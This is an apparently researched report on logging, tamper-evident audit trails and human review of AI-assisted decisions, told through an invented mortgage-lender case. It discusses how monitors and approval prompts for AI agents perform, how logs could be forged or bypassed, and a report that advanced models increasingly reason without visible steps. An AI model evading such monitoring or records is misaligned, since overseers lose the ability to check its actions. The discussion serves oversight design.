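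Microsoft stores the text of conversations separately from the audit log. It says that a tool called Data Security Posture Management for AI "attempts to retrieve" the text for a given log entry. The attempt can fail because an administrator can set the text's retention period to zero days, which leaves the log with identifiers for conversations that no longer exist. For some other AI apps, Microsoft says, retention covers the text only if the customer has also turned on content capture.

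There are good reasons to keep the text of interactions out of a general log. Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, points out in *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* that prompts may contain personal or confidential information that ordinary administrators should not read. An attacker who took over an administrator's account could also collect all the prompts at once. Splunk compares leaving out the text to the way email audit logs omit the subject line and body.

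In Smith's case, metadata could show that Smith used the AI system at 10:12, which model version it ran and that it opened the February payslip. That is enough to establish who had access to the payslip. The metadata does not include the figure of 8,900, so nobody could work out from it why the lender approved the loan.

The lender therefore needs the text as well, but it can store the text separately from the metadata. It can keep the metadata in a log that its security staff search every day, and the text in a restricted store that logs every viewing. The linking identifier connects the two. Both stores need matching retention periods, or the lender will have Microsoft's problem of identifiers that point to deleted records.

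### The model's written reasoning

Many AI models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some products let the customer see or export them. The lender should keep these steps when it can get them. If the steps for case M-48213 include "monthly income 8,900", an investigator can see that the error entered before the model began its analysis. The steps may also show that the model misunderstood a rule, for example by applying the 35% limit to the household instead of the applicant.

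The model generated the reasoning text, just as it generated the sentence about checking bank statements, and a model can reach an answer by steps it never writes down. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The applicant's postcode may therefore have influenced the draft even if the reasoning never mentions it. To find out, the lender would have to run many test applications that differ only in the postcode and compare the results.

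The lender can often check the contents of the reasoning against other records. If the reasoning refers to a payslip, the tool calls and the document store's log should show that the system opened one. The lender should file the reasoning as the model's own account, separately from the record of what the system did.

### What Article 12 requires

*Article 12* of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to trace how the system functioned, to a degree that suits its intended purpose, and they must cover events relevant to three aims:

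- *Risk and substantial modification.* The logs should help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification. A sudden rise in refusals of self-employed applicants might be a sign of the first, and an unplanned change of model might lead to the second.
- *Post-market monitoring.* The provider needs information about how its product performs after sale, for example how often officers at all its customers change the drafts.
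- *Monitoring by the deployer.* The lender needs to follow how the system works in its own branches.

Article 12 doesn't mention prompts, outputs or approvals. It sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. The article sets no such minimum for a mortgage system, so the lender could buy a compliant product and still be unable to find out which officer approved a loan or what the officer saw.

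The article's text does not require logging to follow recognised standards or common specifications, although Sharif writes that it does. But following an officially recognised standard makes compliance easier to show.

### Two unfinished standards

Two standards are meant to fill in the detail. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes what a logging system should be able to do, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 sets out which events a provider should log to meet Article 12. Adam Leon Smith explains in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that the international standard provides the technical foundations and the European one connects them to the law.

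The ISO/IEC draft allows log entries to come from the AI system, its users or outside observers, and neither the recorder nor its storage needs to belong to the AI system. An outside record like the lender's would therefore fit the draft. The draft groups the triggers for logging under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight, and gives a user's override as an example of an event. According to its introduction, developers cannot fully know what they need to log until the system is running.

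Its required contents seem more useful to engineers than to people investigating individual decisions. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, lists error codes, severity, retries and recovery steps, along with times, components and, where privacy permits, user identities. Smith's approval on 3 March would have produced no error code, because every program worked as intended except the document tool, which misread a digit without detecting the error.

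*AI trustworthiness framework*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for some of its requirements, so a provider will need both documents. It has separate clauses on events that point to hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, post-market monitoring and monitoring by deployers. The provider must decide how much traceability its system needs, based partly on whether the possible harm is irreversible.

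Its definition of an event would be very useful to the lender because it includes expected changes that do not occur. An application that reaches the loan system without an officer's review would count, and so would a correction to an applicant's income that triggers no new draft. Logs tend to miss these cases because nothing happens to trigger an entry. Someone has to define the expected step in advance and have a program check whether it is missing.

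However, the draft's definition of traceability is narrower than the lender needs. For the purposes of Article 12, CEN defines it as the ability to use the system's own logs to reconstruct how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The product did both on 3 March, and a log could fully meet this definition without answering the borrower's question.

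Neither text is a settled basis for compliance yet. Adam Leon Smith reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final-draft stage, and a European catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* still listed it as a final draft in December 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body, gives the number as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which may mean the international edition is out or due soon. The page still describes the German version as a final draft.

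prEN 18229-1 is further behind. It went out for public comment, a stage known as the enquiry, on 28 May 2026, and CEN forecasts publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before Article 12 applies to the lender's kind of system. It may arrive with known faults. Under an exceptional measure to speed up AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the latter being the sister body for electrical standards, can skip the final vote after a positive enquiry and leave the comments for the next version. Even after publication, providers can presume that following the standard satisfies the law only once the European Union cites it in its Official Journal.

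A supplier that advertises compliance with prEN 18229-1 today is therefore citing a draft that may still change. The lender would be better protected by writing the fields of the sample record into its contract.

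## Protecting, keeping and deleting the record

Both sides in a dispute over J. Smith's approval on 3 March might want to change the record. The software company would look better if the record showed that its product had recommended a refusal, and the lender would if it showed that Smith had opened the payslip. Cryptographic methods can expose such changes with little computation, but they also make it harder to delete anything, which the law sometimes requires the lender to do.

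### Hashes and hash chains

A *cryptographic hash function* turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a *hash*, which is the digital fingerprint mentioned earlier. One common function, SHA-256, produces codes of 64 letters and digits. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives an entirely different one. Nobody has found a practical way to construct a second text with the same hash. Nobody can calculate the text from the hash either, but someone who guesses the text can check the guess by hashing it and comparing the two hashes.

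If the lender stored a hash beside each record, a forger could change the record and replace its hash too. A *hash chain* makes this harder, because each new hash also depends on the previous one:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is the hash function, and h(i) is the hash stored with record i. The first record has no predecessor, so the chain starts from an agreed value such as zero.

Suppose someone changes "approve" to "refuse" in the first of three records, so that Smith appears to have overruled a correct draft. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened to four characters.

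| Record | Original text | Hash stored on 3 March | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:12 AI system drafts: approve | 7c1e | e09b |
| 2 | 10:14 Smith corrects income to 3,900 | 42d9 | 15f7 |
| 3 | 10:20 Smith approves the loan | b83a | 6ac4 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch at the first record. If the forger has also replaced the first stored hash with e09b, the mismatch appears at the second record instead, because that record's stored hash, 42d9, was computed from the original first hash, 7c1e.

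A harmless change of format can also break the chain. If the lender moves its records to a database that writes 3,900 as 3900.00, the chain will fail the check even though nobody has tampered with the records. Sharif's proposed format for agent logs therefore specifies exactly how to write out a record before hashing it.

### Changes that a plain chain misses

A forger who controls the whole file can change "approve" to "refuse" and then recompute every later hash, which takes a computer less than a second for a day's records. The new chain ends in 6ac4 and is consistent. The forger could also delete the third record, since the first two still form a valid chain.

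The lender can guard against this by depositing a recent hash with someone else. If it sends b83a to an outside archive at six o'clock, a chain that is later recomputed or shortened will no longer match the archive's copy. This protects only the records made before the deposit. With one deposit a day, a forger has until six o'clock to rewrite that day's records, and more frequent deposits leave less time.

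### Merkle trees and signed checkpoints

A borrower's lawyer might want proof that one record is among the million that a lodged hash covers. With a plain hash chain, the lawyer would have to recompute every step from that record to the lodged hash, which could mean reading thousands of other people's records.

A *Merkle tree* avoids this. The lender hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the *root*, remains. Eight records give eight hashes, then four, then two, then the root. To prove that record 3 is among the eight, the lender hands over the record and three hashes: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The lawyer hashes record 3, combines the result with the three hashes in order, and checks that the final hash equals the root.

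Each doubling of the number of records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 records, so proving that one record is among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The proof doesn't show the lawyer anyone else's file.

A *signed checkpoint* is a short statement that the lender signs with a secret cryptographic key. It gives the root, the number of records the root covers and the time. Whoever receives it can show it to a court, and the lender can't easily deny having issued it. But the lender could sign two different checkpoints for the same day and give one to the regulator and the other to the borrower. The regulator and the borrower would discover this only if they compared copies or if everyone looked up checkpoints in the same public place.

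### Write-once storage, timestamps and ledgers

The lender has several ways to put its records or hashes beyond its own reach.

| Method | How it works | Cost | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Refuses to change or delete a file before a set date | Mostly the price of storage | The storage operator and whoever controls the settings |
| Outside timestamping | An authority adds the time to a hash and signs both | Low | The authority and its signing key |
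| Public ledger | Many independent computers keep copies of the published hash | Higher, and fees fluctuate | No single organisation, but the network must keep running and resist rewriting |

Only write-once storage preserves the records themselves. The lender should ask whether an administrator can shorten the storage period, because some products allow it.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) judge that a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audit. They consider a timestamping authority potentially cheaper and simpler than a ledger when two parties have agreed on an auditor in advance. They see the case for a public ledger in disputes between organisations that never agreed whom to trust, such as when one company's AI agent delegates a task to another's and the result causes harm.

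A borrower has not agreed to anything in advance either, but a court can decide whether to trust a timestamping authority that has no stake in the case. The lender could reasonably choose write-once storage with a daily timestamp and leave the ledger to companies whose agents deal with strangers.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues also built and measured a prototype that combines these methods to record what AI agents do. Each entry covers the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that actually ran and its effects. It also identifies the documents the agent used, the software versions and any other agent that delegated the task. The approval field includes the prompt shown to the approver, like the screenshot in the lender's sample record. The prototype leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because some AI companies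 may forbid customers to log it.

The recorder chains the entries and closes a batch after every hundred entries. It builds a Merkle tree over the batch, hashes the tree's root together with the previous batch's code to produce a new 32-byte code, and publishes that code on a public ledger. Because each code depends on the one before, deleting a whole batch leaves a visible gap.

On artificial workloads of 10,000 entries, the full system took a median of 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 512 bytes per entry, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The paper's summary describes the 48 microseconds as added time, but the difference from plain logging is about 27. Closing a batch took longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder also had to prepare and sign a ledger transaction, but both delays are too short for a loan officer to notice.

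To estimate the ledger's cost, the team made 100 transactions on a test network and applied assumed prices. The estimated cost per 100,000 entries was $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If each of the lender's 10,000 monthly decisions produced ten entries, the lender would pay about $2.30 a month on the cheaper network, and a batch would close roughly every ten minutes of the working day.

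The team then tampered with the log at ten positions. On its own, the hash chain exposed every reordering and 90% of edits and deletions, missing only those at the end of the log. Adding Merkle trees exposed all the edits and deletions. Only the ledger exposed a *fork*, in which an operator keeps two versions of the same history, each internally consistent.

These rates are weak evidence of how well the chain would expose a determined forger, because the simulated edits left the later hashes unchanged. A forger who recomputed those hashes would have passed a check of the chain alone. The team also did not test timestamped or signed logs, so the results cannot show that a ledger is worth its extra cost.

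The prototype's structured entries may be as useful to an investigator as its cryptography. In a simulated attack, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant. A search by field returned only that one. The researchers designed both the incident and the queries, so the advantage could be smaller in a real investigation.

### What these methods cannot prove

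All of these methods can show that nobody changed a record after the recorder wrote it, but not that the record was true or that nothing was left out.

In case M-48213, a hash chain would have preserved the false income of 8,900. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their system does not attempt completeness, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry to protect. An intruder who takes over the recorder can also write false entries with valid hashes from then on.

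One proposal is to run the recorder on hardware that can prove which software it is running. This would make it harder, though not impossible, for an operator to disable the recorder secretly.

### How long to keep the record

Article 19 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Providers and deployers each have to keep only the logs under their own control, so the lender needs to know which logs the software company holds.

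Six months is a very short time to keep the logs of a mortgage decision. An applicant refused in March might first hear of an error in October, after the lender had lawfully deleted the logs. Sharif recommends keeping logs from high-risk systems for twelve months to allow time for audits and investigations, but wrongly cites Article 12 as the source of the six-month rule.

Financial institutions often have to keep records for longer. Both articles require institutions with governance duties under EU financial services law to keep the logs as part of the documentation required by that law. The periods differ by country and type of document. EU anti-money-laundering rules require lenders to keep identity checks and transaction records for five years after a customer relationship ends. In the United States, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer credit applications, and recorded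 information used to evaluate them, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. That information would plausibly include an AI draft.

The lender's own record contains screenshots and other details that the AI Act does not require. The main constraint on these is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data. Under its principle of *data minimisation*, the lender may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under *storage limitation*, it may keep data that identifies people only as long as that purpose requires, and not just because the data might be useful one day.

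The lender therefore needs different retention periods for different material. It may have good reason to keep the draft and the approval for a granted loan until the loan ends and the time limit for legal claims has passed. When the lender refuses an applicant, it has no loan to administer, so the time limit for claims matters most. A log of every click an officer made probably has little use after the monthly review.

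The lender must also keep whatever it needs to interpret an old record. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose mortgage chatbot recommends an unsuitable loan. When the customer complains months later, the bank needs to know which model version and prompt template were in use and who had approved them. According to the paper, such facts are scattered across engineers' tools and email threads in many organisations. The lender should keep version 14 of its template and version 9 of its lending rules for as long as it keeps any decision that used them. These files contain no applicants' data, so keeping them rarely conflicts with the GDPR.

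### Access, and records about employees

The sample record shows that Smith had the draft open for 43 seconds. This is personal data about Smith, and the GDPR protects employees as well as customers. National employment law may add conditions. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

Ranking officers by how long they look at each draft would be unfair to those with simpler cases. It would also make the times less reliable, because officers who know that short times count against them can leave the window open while they do something else. The lender should tell staff in advance how it will use the times, and look first at department averages. If half the drafts are open for less than a minute, the workload is a more likely cause than any one officer.

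Ojewale and colleagues want audit trails to have clear permissions, so that internal and outside reviewers can query them legitimately. The Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each entry with its own key, so an auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand can receive three keys and read nothing else. This restriction holds only while the auditor cooperates with the scheme. If a court orders the lender to hand over the key for a whole batch, it can open every entry in that batch.

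Permission to delete records should be separate from permission to read them. The lending department needs to read its own cases, but it shouldn't be able to delete them. Storage administrators can manage encrypted files without the decryption keys. Requiring two people from different departments to approve each deletion takes little effort and makes it harder to get rid of an embarrassing case by passing the deletion off as a privacy request.

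### Erasing content without breaking the chain

The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions. The lender can refuse if the law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for legal claims. Once no exception applies, it has to delete the data, but simply removing a record would break the hash chain. There are two ways to avoid this.

The first is to keep the text in an ordinary database and only a hash of it in the chain. When the lender later deletes the text, the chain still passes every check because nothing in it has changed.

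Sharif's format works this way and adds a procedure for entries that themselves contain personal data. The lender replaces such an entry with a "tombstone", which gives the date and reason for the deletion. The tombstone's content doesn't produce the original entry's hash, so the lender stores that hash in the tombstone, and the checking program uses it to accept the mismatch. A dishonest lender could replace any inconvenient entry with a tombstone, so an auditor should ask to see the request or rule that justified each deletion.

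A hash can also reveal the original text if someone can guess that text. Sharif writes that nobody can recover the original data from a hash, which is wrong in such cases. Suppose the chain contains the hash of "Monthly income 3,900". Anyone who knows the format can hash every whole-number income from 0 to 20,000 in less than a second on a laptop and see which one matches. For a field that contains only "approve" or "refuse", two attempts are enough.

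To prevent this, the lender adds a long random number to each text before hashing it. It stores the number with the text and deletes both together. After the deletion, a curious employee would have to guess the random number as well as the text, which is not feasible.

The second way is to encrypt the text and later destroy the key. The encrypted text stays where it is, but nobody can read it. This is useful for write-once storage and old backups, where the lender cannot delete individual files. The lender must keep the keys somewhere that allows deletion, and backups of the keys must expire too, because the text can still be read if one copy of its key remains. If the lender loses a key by accident, it also loses a record that it may be legally required to keep.

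The Agent Flight Recorder shows how easily this can go wrong. It calculates each entry's key from a batch key, and each batch key from a master secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that deleting an entry's key achieves nothing while the batch key survives, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate it. By the same reasoning, anyone with the master secret can recalculate the batch key. If the lender did manage to destroy a batch key, doing so would erase up to a hundred entries, most of them about other borrowers.

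A lender that expects to erase individual cases should encrypt each one with its own randomly generated key and put a hash of the encrypted text in the chain. The prototype hashes the unencrypted text, so even after the key is deleted, someone could guess the text and check the guess against the hash.

According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, whether destroying a key satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person. An entry that shows case M-48213 and a time may still identify the borrower if another system links the case number to a name.

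### The ChatGPT preservation order

A lawsuit can stop a company from deleting records. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. The Times and other publishers wanted to see ChatGPT's conversations with users to find out how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI had told users that it would permanently remove deleted chats within 30 days unless it had to keep them for legal or security reasons.

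In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to preserve all the logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would set those chats aside without a court order. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

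The next day OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider, writing that the order made the company disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations. Wang declined. On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

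OpenAI's chief operating officer, Lightcap (2025), explained in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts, including paid ones, and most businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt. Businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement were unaffected because OpenAI never stored their requests and answers.

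OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named, wherever the users were. Lightcap said only a small, audited legal and security team could access the stored data.

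The court separately ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Stein upheld that order in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. In March, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

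In July the publishers asked for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order, and had to replace more than a million of the 20 million selected conversations because the originals were gone. They also say it made tens of billions of logs unsearchable by compressing them. The sample OpenAI first delivered contained 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, roughly a thousand per conversation, and Wang called the data "unusable".

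OpenAI opposed the motion on 14 August. According to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026), it argued that the publishers were mischaracterising events and objecting to routine practices in a heavily litigated case. There was no reported ruling on sanctions by early December. In November, Rijo wrote in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) that the court had not yet decided whether OpenAI's use of the articles was lawful.

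The invented lender could be affected by such a case without being a party to it. If its software company relies on an AI developer that normally deletes data after 30 days, an order against that developer could require it to keep applicants' financial details for much longer. The lender's privacy notice should therefore not promise deletion without exception. A zero-retention agreement avoids this problem, but it leaves the developer with no copy to help settle a later dispute, so the lender's own record becomes more important.

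The lender may also have to stop deleting records when a borrower sues, so its deletion program needs a way to pause the deletion of particular records, including the scheduled destruction of their keys. OpenAI told the court that it had no existing way to preserve only the conversations that referred to the publishers' content, a statement the publishers now call false. A lender that files its records by case number can put a hold on M-48213 and keep deleting the rest on schedule.

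## What human reviewers catch and miss

A good record of 3 March would show that J. Smith approved a wrong draft. To judge whether that was bad luck, the lender needs to know how often people in Smith's position stop an AI system's errors. In experiments, people have stopped anywhere from about one in seven errors to most of them.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, can ask its user to approve commands before it runs them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's test of how well users review these commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether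 the tester approved it. The swap changed only the text on the screen, so nothing dangerous ran.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, which judges each command without asking the user, stopped 937, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length.

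Anthropic also reports how the two sets of decisions overlap, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. They would have stopped about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. Having a person review what the classifier let through would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, which is very little for the work involved.

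With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The set-up is a bigger source of doubt. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command could not harm anything of theirs, and developers protecting their own code might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care than they otherwise would. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

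Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the result supports its decision, announced in the same article, to make the classifier the default for most subscribers. Anthropic built the classifier to block destructive and irreversible commands, so the test suited it. The article also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier or the testers stopped in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

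### Players who expected threats

A browser game from mid-2026 put people in a similar position but told them to look for threats. Players approved or denied an AI coding agent's commands under time pressure. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, written by the game's developer, players made 409,000 decisions in more than 40,000 runs, and the average player missed about a third of the threats.

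That is a catch rate of roughly 66%, nearly five times that of Anthropic's testers. However, about 34% of the commands in the game were threats, far more than a developer would meet at work. The players also chose to take part, and people who play a computer security game for fun probably know more about security than most.

Many players did well only by blocking many safe commands too. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved every prompt. Players missed 12% of the obviously destructive commands, but 35% of those in which the agent read files it should not have, such as stored passwords. A wrong mortgage draft is more like the second kind of threat, because nothing in its wording looks alarming.

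### Physicians with wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. Aviation researchers first described it, and medical researchers later found it in doctors using decision software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, recounts an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

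The AI in that experiment was simulated. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, used real output from ChatGPT and physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in how to use and question it. Each of the 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult a version in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six cases. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnosis, the evidence and the proposed next steps.

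Physicians with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, the gap in those was about 28 points. Physicians could choose whether to look at the advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

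The 20 hours of training were not enough to prevent the damage. The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

A second trial tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from a newer ChatGPT model, and again three contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two cues, which the researchers call a *nudge* because they steer attention without restricting choice. The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The second was a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a red, amber or green light, which averaged scores from three AI models of different families.

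Qazi and colleagues report that the group with the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Participants got both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. I hesitate to apply this result elsewhere because researchers inserted the errors, and three other models had a good chance of noticing them. When a model makes its own mistake, other models may make it too, and the light would then be green for a wrong answer.

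Evidence from ordinary hospital work is consistent with the trials. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a pilot on 100 hospital admissions in New York. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of AI-drafted summaries than of physician-written ones, but senior doctors who then reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts.

### Courts, lending and hiring

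The closest match to the lender's officers may be the attorneys who review debt cases for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When someone is sued over a debt and never responds, the court can rule for the creditor by default, but the attorneys must first check more than a dozen legal requirements. Like the invented officers, they have about four minutes per case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) re-examined 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it.

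They then had 66 law students each review twelve cases of this kind, with up to ten minutes per case. Some worked alone, while others saw an AI recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the case file and links to the source pages. Students who saw the recommendations were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took about a quarter less time.

The assisted students also caught most of the assistant's mistakes. In a few cases they accepted a wrong recommendation where students without the assistant had reached the right answer, but good recommendations helped in more cases than that. Serious defects were rare in the sample, so the figures for them are rough. For example, in 18 reviews where the creditor had requested too much, 94% of assisted students objected, compared with 61% of the others.

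A study of bankers and recruiters is less encouraging. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

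The warning made no visible difference. Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. They did not follow either very closely, choosing the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time even when the system rated that applicant much higher. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a machine's advice *algorithm aversion*, not automation bias. Even this limited influence was enough to change the outcome, as participants slightly favoured women without AI but favoured men with the generic system.

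A lender's officers could therefore often overrule the AI system and still reproduce its bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. However, in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment at a large European savings bank, bankers who had the final say over AI investment advice did not override it inefficiently.

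### Rare errors and long queues

At the lender, 98 of every 100 drafts are correct, so an officer who checks them all usually finds nothing wrong and may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of effort. Anthropic's testers who met the dangerous command after at least 50 ordinary prompts faced similar odds, and they stopped it about one time in twenty. The game's players faced a threat in every third command and stopped about two-thirds of the threats. The two groups differed in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to rarity.

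Repetition makes this worse. In the browser game, players improved over the first few commands but missed more threats towards the end of a run. They were also running out of time by then, so haste may explain some of the extra misses.

The best-tested remedy for repetition is to ask people less often. Anthropic uses a classifier that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

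The lender could similarly compare incomes before each approval, not just at night, and hold back any draft that doesn't match. That would have stopped the draft on 3 March without relying on Smith's attention. Breaks and rotation might help with the remaining queue, but none of these experiments tested them.

Training has a mixed record. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with the general public. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of their responses, and the cadets did so in 3.9% of theirs. The cadets were no more willing than the public to accept correct advice. They also differ from the public in many ways besides training.

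### Time pressure

Time pressure does not always make reviewers approve more wrong answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In about 7% of the 560 assisted assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the share was above 25%. That rate was the same with and without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth under pressure.

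The Los Angeles court offers a cruder comparison. It rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, although six had defects serious enough to require rejection. Law students without AI rejected 73% of cases with such defects. The difference could be due to the students' extra time (ten minutes instead of four) or to their written checklist, since the court's staff had no standard one.

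Giving the lender's officers ten minutes per draft instead of four would take 83 hours a day instead of 33, or about seven more officers. Making each check faster is cheaper. Worledge and colleagues found that reviewers saved the most time when they would otherwise have to search many pages for a specific fact, because the assistant's quotation took them straight to it. Showing Smith the payslip's income line beside the draft would save time in the same way.

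### Seeing the AI's answer first

An officer who reads "Affordability: pass" before looking at the documents no longer has an independent opinion to compare with the draft. Smith had the correct income but had not calculated the instalment as a share of it. If the software had asked for Smith's own decision first, Smith would have had to calculate that share and would probably have noticed that it was over the limit.

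In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment, trainee teachers who answered before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to follow bad advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with 41,809 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and the risk of rearrest. When the AI disagreed with people's first answers, they kept correct answers 80% of the time but accepted the AI's correction of wrong ones only 34% of the time.

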